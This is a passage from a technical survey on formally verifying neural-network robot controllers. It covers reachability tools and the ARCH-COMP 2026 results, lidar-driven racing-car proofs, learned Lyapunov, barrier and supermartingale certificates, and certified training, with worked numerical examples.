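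A zonotope avoids this. It consists of a centre c and vectors g₁, …, gₖ, and contains every point c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₖgₖ with each ε between −1 and 1. Rotating it only rotates the vectors, so rotation adds no error. At a ReLU, however, the tool has to enclose the function between two parallel lines and add a new vector for the gap. In the toy loop, the lines for ReLU(x) are 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and the next set is [−1.25, 0.5].

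A star set also allows linear constraints on the ε values, so it can represent the whole triangle around a ReLU, bounded by 0, x and the upper line. This is enough to recover the true set in the example, but the tool must solve a linear program whenever it needs a bound.

A Taylor model stores a polynomial function of the starting state and an interval that bounds the error. On [−1, 1], the quadratic 0.9375 + 0.5x − 0.5x² stays within 0.0625 of the toy policy, whereas the best straight line is off by up to 0.25.

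| Representation | Next set in the toy loop | Tools that use it |
|---|---|---|
| True set | [−1, 0.5] | |
| Separate ranges for x and u | [−1.5, 1] | Plain interval arithmetic |
| Zonotope | [−1.25, 0.5] | JuliaReach, for the network |
| Star set | [−1, 0.5] | NNV |
| Quadratic plus error interval | [−1, 0.5625] | Verisig and POLAR, with Taylor models |

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the ε values and can represent curved sets, as Taylor models can. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the dynamics and has to convert between them and zonotopes at each control step.

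*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) considers networks built from the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth S-shaped alternative to the ReLU. The function g(t) = σ(tz) starts at 0.5, satisfies the differential equation g′ = z·g·(1 − g), and reaches σ(z) at t = 1, so a layer of the network can be treated as a system of differential equations running from t = 0 to t = 1. Verisig rewrites the whole network in this form, combines it with the robot's own equations, and passes the result to Flow*, an existing tool that computes Taylor models for differential equations. POLAR instead propagates Taylor models through the layers directly.

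In their first case study, Ivanov and colleagues trained a policy for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The usual test requires an average reward of 90 over 100 random starts. They tried to prove a reward of at least 90 from every start between −0.6 and −0.4. The policy acts very differently from different starts, so they split this range into 13 pieces and proved the bound for 12, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The proof failed on the last piece, [−0.6, −0.59], because a run from −0.6 earned only 88, which an average over random starts would easily have hidden.

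Exact reachability is undecidable for nonlinear systems in general, which means no algorithm can settle every case. A reachability tool therefore cannot be complete in the way a verifier for a single ReLU network can, and refining its approximation does not always give an answer.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly ARCH-COMP contest gives the best overview of what these tools can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same server. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models from Flow*. The largest systems, an airplane and a quadrotor, have 12 state variables. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and many were trained to imitate an existing controller rather than by reinforcement learning.

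The table gives how long it took to prove some of the benchmarks. "Decisions" is the number of times the policy acts within the horizon.

| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
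| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | not proved | not proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | not proved | not proved |

In the cruise control benchmark, the car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. The quadrotor must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, starting from anywhere in a box that spans 0.8 units in each of six variables. The two navigation rows show the same task with differently trained controllers. Training with sets of states instead of single points made CORA's proof about 180 times faster.

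Some properties were false. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took 2 to 7 seconds to find a run in which the airplane leaves its safe range. A simulator solves differential equations only approximately, so CORA and JuliaReach each enclosed the run in a small reachable set to make sure that the failure was not a rounding error.

The docking benchmark has only four state variables and linear dynamics, but no tool solved it. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety rule, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target and is the only nonlinear rule in the contest. The looseness of the reachable sets probably also contributed. CORA's set grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, although simulated runs looked stable, and JuliaReach proved the same rule after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

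The cart-pole policy, which balances a pole on a moving cart, acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this high frequency. CORA succeeded only when the starting box was reduced to 40 percent of its original width in each of its four dimensions, or about 2.6 percent of its original volume.

A verdict can depend heavily on how the system is modeled. In the single pendulum benchmark, the policy acts every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach used this timing to prove that the pendulum reaches its target range in time. immrax, which can only model a policy that reacts continuously, found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late under the same network. In an aircraft benchmark, the property should hold for every acceleration that the pilot may choose after an advisory. CORA and CROWN-Reach considered only two fixed rules, always the middle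 acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together. A proof under either rule does not cover a pilot who mixes them.

The tools solved almost the same set of problems as the year before, when the contest used the same benchmarks and hardware. JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model code, cutting its double pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14, but it gained no new proofs. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that NNV split the starting set of the single pendulum into 1,400 pieces and needed 99 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 0.6. NNV left the quadrotor and several smaller systems undecided. Star sets are very precise for a ReLU network, but NNV relies on CORA for nonlinear dynamics and may lose much of that precision when it passes the sets to CORA.

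### How error compounds, and what splitting achieves

The main objection to reachability analysis is that its error grows with the length of the run. In a simple model, each step multiplies the width w of the computed set by a factor L and adds a new approximation error e, so the next width is Lw + e. If L is 0.9, the width settles at 10e and the length of the run hardly matters. If L is 1.1, the starting width grows 117-fold in 50 steps and by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰ in 500.

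L describes the computed sets and can exceed 1 even if the real system is stable. In the toy loop, the true set shrinks towards a point, while the set computed from separate ranges keeps growing. A stable simulation is therefore not evidence that the proof will succeed, as the docking benchmark also suggests.

The starting set is usually split, as in branch and bound, because smaller pieces reduce both the starting width and e. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor. For navigation, it used 640 pieces with the standard controller and 25 with the robust one.

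The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of state variables. With L = 1.1, ten more steps make the final set about 2.6 times as wide, so each piece has to be 2.6 times narrower. With four uncertain variables, that requires about 45 times as many pieces. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property in about 10 seconds for a box 100 times narrower in each of six directions. If pieces that small were necessary, covering the original box would take 10¹² of them and more than 300,000 years of computing. CORA took 33 seconds for the whole box, so a better set representation can help far more than splitting.

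### A racing car steered by lidar

In the competition, the policies read state variables such as position and speed. Many robots receive sensor readings instead, so the tool must also bound the possible readings in every reachable state. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tried this with the F1/10, a model racing car whose lidar measures distances along 1,081 laser rays. To simplify the task, they kept the throttle constant, so the policy only steered. The car had to drive for seven seconds, down a corridor and around a right-angled corner, without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall.

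Its state has only four variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. Most of the difficulty comes from the sensor model. A ray that meets a wall at an angle φ from the perpendicular has length d/cos φ, where d is the distance to the wall. If the wall is 0.75 metres away and the angle is 80 degrees, an uncertainty of one degree either way in the heading lets the reading range from 3.93 to 4.79 metres, but if the ray hits the wall head-on, the reading changes by only about a tenth of a millimetre. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and Verisig must follow both cases separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

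Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 networks that took 21 sensor rays as input and had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. They cut the 20-centimetre range of starting positions into slices of half a centimetre or less, and Verisig proved ten of the networks safe. The slowest took an average of 6.4 hours per slice, or about 255 hours for all 40 slices, although the slices can run in parallel. With 41 rays, Verisig finished all but 2 of the smaller network's 100 slices, and they stopped those two after 24 hours. Verisig did not finish the larger network with 41 rays, or either network with 61. It spent only about 10 percent of the time on the neural network and nearly all the rest on the car and its sensor.

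They then drove the real car ten times with each of the 21-ray networks. In a corridor where they had covered most reflective surfaces, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. In the unmodified corridor, where laser beams bounced off shiny surfaces and made walls seem to be missing, 72 were. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the corridor resembles the model. However, their results do not show that verified networks drove better than unverified ones in the covered corridor, where the ten verified networks were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the two that Verisig could not verify were safe in 19 of 20.

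### Proving one track segment at a time

Splitting the starting set does nothing to shorten the run, and a car that laps a track has no natural horizon. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, divided the run itself. They built tracks from five kinds of segment: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. Each segment has an entry region and an exit region of car states. The proof has two parts:

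1. From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall.
2. Every exit region lies inside the entry region of every segment that may follow.

By induction, the car then completes any finite sequence of these segments. The reachability error resets at each entry region, so it no longer builds up over a lap. Because a straight can have any length, it needs its own induction, in which the car repeatedly returns to the same small set of positions and headings while moving forward.

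Dividing the task also made training easier. Single networks with up to 256 units per layer never learned to complete a full lap safely. Ivanov and colleagues instead trained one steering network for each turning angle, along with a predictor that identifies the current segment from the lidar reading. The predictor is sometimes wrong, especially far from a turn. The proof accounts for these errors because it covers the predictor and the steering networks together.

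The entry region is only about 8 centimetres wide, allows headings within a range of about 0.4 degrees, and fixes the speed at 2.4 metres per second. Every controller has to bring the car back into this region by the end of its segment. The policy also reads the lidar only ten times a second, so the car can travel about 24 centimetres into a new segment before the policy reacts. Covering this uncertainty took 1,000 separate proofs per turn, each averaging between 6 and 12 hours. The four turns together required about 36,500 hours of computation, or 19 days on an 80-core machine running at full capacity. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored the delay, 20 proofs per turn were enough and the total was about 208 hours, so including this one additional uncertain quantity multiplied the computing time by about 175.

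Composition is the stronger of the two replies to the objection about compounding error, but it only works for tasks with stages that end in a small, predictable set of states. Navigating corridors has such stages, but a robot moving through a crowd may never return to a state that the analysis has already covered.

### Computing a risk instead of a yes or no

Some policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that the network computes, and some robots have motors that occasionally fail. The reachable set then often contains a crash, even if one is unlikely, so it is more useful to know how probable a crash is. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound this probability with a finite abstraction. They divide the state space into cells, and in each cell a verifier bounds the probability that the policy gives to each action.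 The dynamics model determines which cells can come next. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within ranges. A probabilistic model checker then computes the highest crash probability consistent with those ranges.

For example, suppose a robot alternates between a cell "far" from an obstacle and a cell "near" it. The verifier shows that in "near" the policy brakes with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99. The robot returns to "far" if it brakes and crashes otherwise. Ten decisions starting from "far" include five in "near", so the risk of a crash lies between 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent, and 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent. The policy may brake with probability 0.99 almost everywhere in the cell and with 0.95 only in one corner, but the upper bound uses 0.95 for every visit. Splitting the cell narrows the gap between the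 two bounds.

In this method, approximation error raises the bound on the risk instead of making the proof fail, and an engineer can still use a bound of, say, 2 percent. But the cells have to cover every state the robot might visit. With ten intervals per variable, a system with four state variables has up to 10,000 cells, and the quadrotor from the competition would have up to 10¹².

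## Learning a certificate and asking the verifier to refute it

Reachability analysis has to follow the run, and its error can grow with every step. A certificate avoids the need to follow the run. It is a function that assigns a number to every state, chosen so that an inequality about a single step implies a claim about runs of any length. In the earlier example of the car near a wall, the distance p was the certificate, because every permitted decision kept it positive.

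A person can find that certificate by looking at the problem, but this isn't possible for most learned controllers. Researchers instead train a second neural network as the certificate and use a verifier to search for states where it fails.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a chosen state x*, called the equilibrium, such as a pendulum balanced upright. For a closed loop that moves in steps, the conditions are

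V(x*) = 0, and for every other state x in the region, V(x) > 0 and V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x).

V behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, which decreases until the ball rests at the bottom. In continuous time, the last condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0, so V decreases along the direction of motion. Many studies require V to decrease by at least a fixed fraction κ per step, which also sets a minimum rate of convergence. With κ = 0.1, V is at most about half a percent of its starting value after 50 steps.

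These conditions usually hold only in a limited region, and they prove nothing about a run that leaves it. The usual safeguard is a sublevel set, which contains every state with V(x) < ρ for some number ρ. If this set lies inside the region, a run that starts in the set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. The set is then a proven part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system reaches the equilibrium.

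A barrier function B proves that a run never enters an unsafe set. It needs two thresholds, β < α, and three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ β for every starting state.
- B(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state.
- B does not rise in a step from any state with B(x) ≤ β.

Along any run, the certificate's value starts at or below β and can never rise to α. This proves safety, but the robot might stand still forever. In continuous time, Li and colleagues use a function h that is positive in the safe set and zero on its edge, and require dh/dt ≥ −a·h for some a > 0. The robot can approach the edge but must slow down as it gets closer, and h never falls below h(0)·e^(−at).

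A *control* barrier function requires only that, in each state, at least one available action satisfies this inequality. The robot can then run any policy and replace an action only when that action violates the inequality. Wang (2023), in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained such functions for a pendulum and a navigation task, using bound propagation and branch and bound to verify them. Whenever the verifier could not prove the conditions on a region of the state space, Wang's program drew more training data from that region.

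### Fit, query, refit

The standard way to find a certificate is counterexample-guided synthesis, a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner fits a candidate V, and often the policy as well, to a finite set of sampled states. The training loss adds up how far each state violates the conditions.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for any state that violates them.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this state to the samples and fits again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the loop ends with a certificate.

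The final proof does not depend on how the learner found V, however crude the training, because the verifier checks V from scratch.

A closed loop with two state variables shows the procedure at work:

x1⁺ = 0.5x1 + 2x2, x2⁺ = 0.5x2.

The learner tries functions of the form V = x1² + c·x2², starting with c = 1, which makes V the squared distance from the origin. The verifier returns the point (0, 1) as a counterexample. The next state is (2, 0.5), so V rises from 1 to 4.25 and the candidate fails. The system is still stable, because the state moves away from the origin at first but then passes through (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125) and (1, 0.0625) and shrinks to zero.

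To get a decrease at (0, 1), c must exceed 16/3, or about 5.3, so the learner tries c = 6. The verifier now returns (4/3, 1). The next state is (8/3, 0.5), and V rises from 7.78 to 8.61. A decrease at this point requires c > 64/9, or about 7.1, and the learner moves to c = 8. In one step V then falls by

0.75x1² − 2x1x2 + 2x2² = 0.75(x1 − 4x2/3)² + (2/3)x2²,

which is positive everywhere except at the origin. This is a proof for every starting state and every run length. The same function works as a barrier. V is 8 at (0, 1) and at least 9 wherever x1 ≥ 3, so a run from (0, 1) never reaches a wall at x1 = 3.

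The loop needed only two counterexamples because it had one number to adjust and each counterexample ruled out a whole range of values for it. A neural certificate has hundreds or thousands of weights, and correcting it at one state can break it at another. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) extends the loop to systems that switch between several modes of behaviour. It uses one function per mode and also requires the function's value to fall at every switch.

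### From an SMT solver to bound propagation

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together. The Lyapunov function was a small network with smooth tanh units, because the continuous-time condition involves its gradient. The controller was almost always linear, and its training started from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design that is reliable only near the equilibrium, where the dynamics are almost linear.

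The verifier was dReal, an SMT solver that handles functions such as sine and tanh. dReal is correct when it reports that no violation exists, but a point it reports as a violation may violate only a slightly stricter version of the conditions. Such a spurious counterexample does no harm here because it becomes one more training sample.

Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300 to 600 percent larger than those of LQR. But for their two larger systems, they loosened the conditions slightly at the end to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those results are weaker than a proof of the original inequalities.

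*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) made the controller a neural network too and replaced the SMT solver with a mixed-integer solver. Mixed-integer solvers handle ReLU networks better, but they need the robot's dynamics to be piecewise linear, which is only approximately true for most robots.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, switched to α,β-CROWN and gave it the controller, the dynamics and the Lyapunov function as a single expression. Earlier methods called a computationally demanding solver in every round. Yang and colleagues instead searched for counterexamples with gradient attacks during training and ran the verifier only afterwards. The attacks can miss violations, but the final verification would catch them. The researchers also penalised large network weights during training to make verification easier.

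Their other change concerns the query. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box and then took the largest sublevel set inside it. Much of the box lies outside that sublevel set, so the verifier had to prove a decrease in places where the result was useless and sometimes false. Yang and colleagues instead ask the verifier to show that every state in the box satisfies one of two alternatives:

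- V falls and the next state is still in the box.
- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the set to be certified.

The certified set is the part of the sublevel set that lies in the box, and it can now reach the box's edges. In the two-variable example with c = 8 and a box from −1 to 1 in each direction, the older method certifies the ellipse V < 1, which just touches the edges at x1 = ±1. The new query still succeeds at ρ = 4/3, which makes the certified area about 26 percent larger. For a larger ρ, some states near (2/3, 1/3) would jump out of the box.

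The gain is greater on harder systems. When Yang and colleagues trained on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane using the older condition, gradient attacks always found violations, so verification could not succeed. They obtained a proof with the new condition.

| Study and system | State variables in the proof | Region searched | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang: pendulum | 2 | within 6 of upright | 0.6 s |
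| Chang: path following | 2 | within 0.8 of the path state | 0.2 s |
| Chang: two-link arm, loosened conditions | 4 | within 0.5 of upright | 458 s |
| Yang: pendulum | 2 | ±12 in each variable | 33 s |
| Yang: path tracking | 2 | ±3 in each variable | 39 s |
| Yang: planar quadrotor | 6 | ±0.75 in position, ±90° in tilt | 1.1 hours |
| Yang: pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | ±72° in angle | 94 s |
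| Yang: planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | ±0.1 m in height, ±36° in tilt | 8.9 hours |

The controllers and regions differ, so these times don't compare the solvers fairly. Yang and colleagues made a closer comparison by running α,β-CROWN on networks that an earlier mixed-integer method had trained. Verification took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart-pole, and 217 instead of 1,935 for a planar aircraft with six state variables. The older method was faster for the pendulum, where startup took up most of α,β-CROWN's 11 seconds.

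The last two rows of the table cover controllers that do not receive the full state. A third network, the observer, estimates the state from the measurements, and the proof has to include its estimation error. Including this error doubles the number of variables, from two to four for the pendulum and from four to eight for the quadrotor. The quadrotor measured its height above flat ground with six lidar rays. Its controller and observer each had only two layers of eight units, and V was a quadratic function.

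The size of a certified region also depends on how strong the motors are. Earlier pendulum studies, including the one by Chang and colleagues, allowed 8.15 times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. In their version with angle measurements, Yang and colleagues allowed a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so the motor cannot simply lift the pendulum from the side.

Their paper also exposes an error in an earlier proof. The mixed-integer study of the planar aircraft was meant to leave out a tiny box around the equilibrium, where all six variables are within 0.1 of zero. Its code instead left out every state in which *any* variable was within 0.1 of zero, which is about 47 percent of the volume when the variables range from −1 to 1. The solver handled the query correctly, but it was the wrong query. After the study's developers corrected the code, Yang and colleagues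 could not get training to finish on this system.

### The states next to the equilibrium

That study reasonably left out a small box around the equilibrium. V is zero at the equilibrium and stays zero, so it does not decrease there. Near the equilibrium, V does decrease, but by so little that even a small approximation error hides it.

In the two-variable example, V falls by 0.75x1² − 2x1x2 + 2x2². On a box that extends a distance r from the origin in each direction, a verifier that bounds each term separately gets a lower bound of 0 for the squared terms and −2r² for the middle term. Its bound on the sum is therefore −2r², although the true minimum is 0. Halving the box reduces this error to a quarter, but the error the proof can tolerate shrinks just as fast, so the pieces that touch the origin stay undecided however often the verifier splits the box.

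Most studies therefore exclude a small neighbourhood around the equilibrium. Chang and colleagues cut out a ball and argue that disturbances of this size are physically insignificant. This is reasonable for many robots, but it changes the claim. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) points out that such a proof can provide practical stability, which roughly means that the system ends up near the equilibrium, but does not establish convergence to the equilibrium.

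The shape of the excluded region also matters, because a run might enter a ball, leave it and re-enter. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) instead excludes a small sublevel set of V. In continuous time, V is falling all along the edge of this set, so a run that enters it cannot leave. Li and colleagues guarantee that, for two levels c1 < c2, every run that starts with V ≤ c2 reaches V ≤ c1 in finite time and stays there. They also have to check that the motion points inwards wherever the set V ≤ c2 meets the edge of the box.

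Very close to the equilibrium, the verifier cannot prove that the certificate decreases. The dynamics there are almost linear, however, so an analytic bound on the error of the linear approximation can prove it. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses this kind of argument for an inner neighbourhood and runs dReal or α,β-CROWN only on the shell around it. Together, the two proofs establish convergence to the equilibrium. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) splits the proof in a similar way.

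Yang and colleagues keep the equilibrium in the query. They build the networks so that V is exactly zero there and the controller outputs exactly the action that holds the system still. They also make α,β-CROWN split at the equilibrium, so that it sits at the corner of several boxes instead of inside one. A linear bound can be zero at the equilibrium and positive in the rest of the box only if the equilibrium is at a corner.

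### Docking a spacecraft in stages

Stability alone is often not enough. A docking spacecraft, for example, must reach its goal and obey a speed limit on the way. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines Lyapunov and barrier certificates in a single function V. V must be at most β on the starting states and at least α > β on the unsafe ones. From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, V must fall by at least ε per step. V cannot fall forever, so the spacecraft reaches the goal, and it cannot pass through an unsafe state on the way.

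The task has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus a small amount that rises with distance. Every reachability tool in the 2026 competition failed on this kind of rule. Mandal and colleagues replaced it with a conservative linear approximation and shrank the round docking zone to a square, since their verifier, Marabou, works with linear constraints.

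They first trained controllers of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated 4,000 runs of each. Nearly all the controllers learned to dock, but the share of safe runs varied erratically with size: 5 percent with two layers of 32 units, 100 percent with 64 and 92 percent with 200. Docking took about 50 steps, so a direct query about a whole run would need about 50 copies of the network, while checking the certificate involves only one step. They chose a controller with two layers of 20 units and a certificate with two layers of 30.

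Even so, the plain loop almost always failed. Mandal and colleagues ran it five times for each of five square starting regions, with a limit of 12 hours. It succeeded once, for the smallest square, which extends 1 metre from the target in each direction.

Two changes made the method work. The first, called filtering, fixes the value of V by hand in the goal and in the unsafe set, where simple rules define both. The network then only has to learn V for the states in between, and the condition on unsafe states holds automatically. With filtering, the loop succeeded in all five attempts for the 2-metre square and took two hours on average. It still produced certificates for the 3-metre square but failed for the 4-metre and 5-metre squares.

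The second change, composition, trains a chain of controllers. The first brings the spacecraft to the goal from a small region. The next starts from a larger region and only has to reach the states that the first certificate proved safe. Ivanov and colleagues similarly divided a racing track into segments, but here each certificate supplies the region where the next stage may end. A chain of five covered a square extending 11 metres in each direction, after a little over nine hours.

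The guarantee of arrival has no useful deadline. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷ and the value in the goal to −10, with β = 1. A function that fell from 1 to −10 at this minimum rate would take 110 million steps, compared with about 50 in simulation. The proof also covers only the spacecraft's state at each decision, not the motion between decisions. Both limits come from the conditions the team chose, and a larger ε would give an earlier deadline if the learner could satisfy it.

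The comparison with reachability also needs care. In the competition, a tool has to prove that a fixed controller is safe. Mandal and colleagues let the loop retrain the controller along with the certificate, which makes a proof easier to obtain.

### Certificates that bound a probability

Wind, sensor noise and slipping wheels make the next state partly random, written as f(x, π(x), ω) with a random disturbance ω. V may then rise in an unlucky step even if the controller is good. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, survey certificates that only have to fall on average. A random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale. To prove that the robot reaches a target while avoiding an unsafe set with probability at least p, V must satisfy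 four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V ≤ 1 on all starting states.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) on all unsafe states.
- Outside the target, wherever V ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected next value is at most V(x) − ε for some ε > 0.

The same mathematics applies to a gambler who enters a casino with 1 euro, never borrows and plays only fair or losing games. The gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100 euros, because a higher chance would make the expected winnings exceed the stake. For p = 0.99, V starts at 1 or less and would have to reach 100 before the robot could be in an unsafe state, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 percent. The strict average fall of ε in V ensures that the run cannot continue forever, so the robot must reach the target if V never reaches 100.

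This bound holds for runs of unlimited length, whereas risk accumulates with every decision in the cell-based method of Bacci and Parker. But the bound is only as reliable as the assumed distribution of ω.

The average creates a new difficulty for the verifier because nobody has a general formula for the expected value of a neural network's output that could be passed to a solver. Chatterjee and colleagues divide the possible disturbances into small cells and compute the highest value that interval bounds allow for V in each. Adding these values, weighted by the probability of each cell, gives an upper bound on the expectation.

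This works for one state at a time, and there are infinitely many states. The verifier therefore checks a grid and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. A Lipschitz constant L of a function is a limit on its steepness, so that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. Suppose every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes the action by at most L_π·τ, the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)·τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V·L_f(1 + L_π)·τ. V at the current state also changes, by up to L_V·τ. The total is K·τ, where

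K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

If the expected value falls by more than K·τ at every grid point, it falls at every state in between. For example, with K = 20 and τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.2, so an expected fall of 0.5 at a grid point guarantees one of at least 0.3 at all states around it.

A high probability requires a steep V, which in turn requires a fine grid. For p = 0.999999, V has to climb from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to climb from 0 to 13.8. This makes the condition on the average somewhat harder to satisfy, but the gentler slope still allows a coarser grid. In an example for p = 0.9999, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each direction,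 which reduces the number of points by a factor of at least 3,600 when there are two state variables.

Badings and colleagues also tightened the Lipschitz constants. The simple method multiplies the largest possible amplification of each layer, which assumes the worst case occurs in every layer at once. By tracking how much each unit matters to the later layers, they cut the bound for a small example network from 10 to 6. Adding a second technique, which treats a ReLU as the average of its input and its input's absolute value, lowered it to 4. They also refined the grid only where a check failed and a finer grid could help. It can't help if a condition is false at the grid point itself, so that point goes to the learner as a counterexample.

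On a pendulum with random disturbances, their version of the older method took 12 minutes to prove a probability of 80 percent and failed at 90 percent. The improved method proved 99.9999 percent in just over two minutes. The policy and the certificate each had three layers of 128 units, much larger than the networks in the Lyapunov studies. Results were weaker on bigger systems. For a robot with three state variables, the method proved 99.99 percent but not 99.9999 percent, and for a system with four, it succeeded on only five of ten random seeds. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a different method for random systems in continuous time, with conditions that an SMT solver can check directly.

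### When the loop does not end

Nothing guarantees that the loop stops. Chatterjee and colleagues say that gradient descent may miss a valid certificate and that a new round can be worse than the last. In practice the loop runs until it succeeds or reaches a time limit.

The loop can fail to end even when a solution is close. In the two-variable example, suppose the learner always picks the smallest c that stops V from rising at the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns (1, 1), c becomes 7. If it then returns (1.2, 1), c becomes 7.09. After that, c can keep rising towards 64/9 forever without passing it. Requiring a small margin solves the problem in this example. If V must fall by at least 0.1 at (1, 1), c becomes 7.13, which is already a valid certificate. Mandal and colleagues build such margins into their training losses, as do Badings and colleagues. Mandal and colleagues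 also found large differences in time between attempts at the same task, so luck matters enough to make running several loops in parallel worthwhile.

A more basic worry is that failure to find a certificate proves nothing about the robot. With c fixed at 1, the learner in the example would never find a certificate, even though the system is stable. Realistic function classes have the same problem. Chang and colleagues cite simple polynomial systems that always return to equilibrium but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Neural networks are more flexible, which is a good reason to use them, but training may not find a suitable network even if one exists. A certificate can also understate where a controller works. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certified a controller that levitates an iron ball and found that V decreased on a larger set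 than the certified region. The lidar quadrotor likewise flew well from most starting states in its box, including many outside the region that Yang and colleagues had certified.

An inconclusive loop matters more to a tester than to a developer. A developer wants some safe controller and can change the policy until the proof works, as nearly all of these studies do, so an inconclusive loop mostly wastes computing time. A tester who has to judge a finished policy must freeze it and train only the certificate, which Chatterjee and colleagues also allow for. The verifier's counterexamples then refute successive candidates for V, but they need not be states from which the robot fails. The tester can start simulations from these states, and a crash would show that the policy is unsafe. If all the simulated runs are safe and the loop times out, the tester still has no verdict on the policy.

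## Training the controller so that the proof succeeds

When a proof times out, the methods described so far mostly change the proof, using tighter sets, more splitting or a different certificate. Certified training instead changes the controller to make it easier to verify. Ordinary training rewards a network for behaving well, regardless of how hard that behaviour will be to prove. Certified training also computes the verifier's bounds during training and penalises the network whenever the bounds are too loose for a proof.

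### From a bound to a penalty

Suppose the toy policy has one adjustable weight w:

u = ReLU(x + 1) − w·ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

Setting w = 1 gives the original policy, and the property is again u ≥ −0.5. Interval arithmetic now gives a lower bound of −w on u, which is −1 for the original policy. The proof succeeds if −w ≥ −0.5, so the penalty is the shortfall, max(0, w − 0.5). At w = 1 the penalty is 0.5 and rises with w, so gradient descent lowers w until it reaches 0.5. A single pass of interval arithmetic then proves the property.

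The same procedure works for larger networks because bound propagation consists of simple arithmetic that training software can differentiate. Li and colleagues consider this a practical advantage of α,β-CROWN over solvers such as dReal.

Training on counterexamples would not have changed w. The true minimum of u is 0 for w up to 2 and 2 − w for larger w, so no counterexample exists until w exceeds 2.5. When w is between 0.5 and 2.5, the policy is safe but interval arithmetic cannot prove it, and only a penalty on the bound changes w.

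This also shows that certified training can change a policy's behaviour only to make the proof succeed. The original policy was already safe, and its command levelled off at 1. After training, the command keeps rising to 1.5 at x = 1. A tighter verifier would have made this change unnecessary, since the linear bounds described earlier prove the property for every w up to 2.5.

### Training on boxes instead of points

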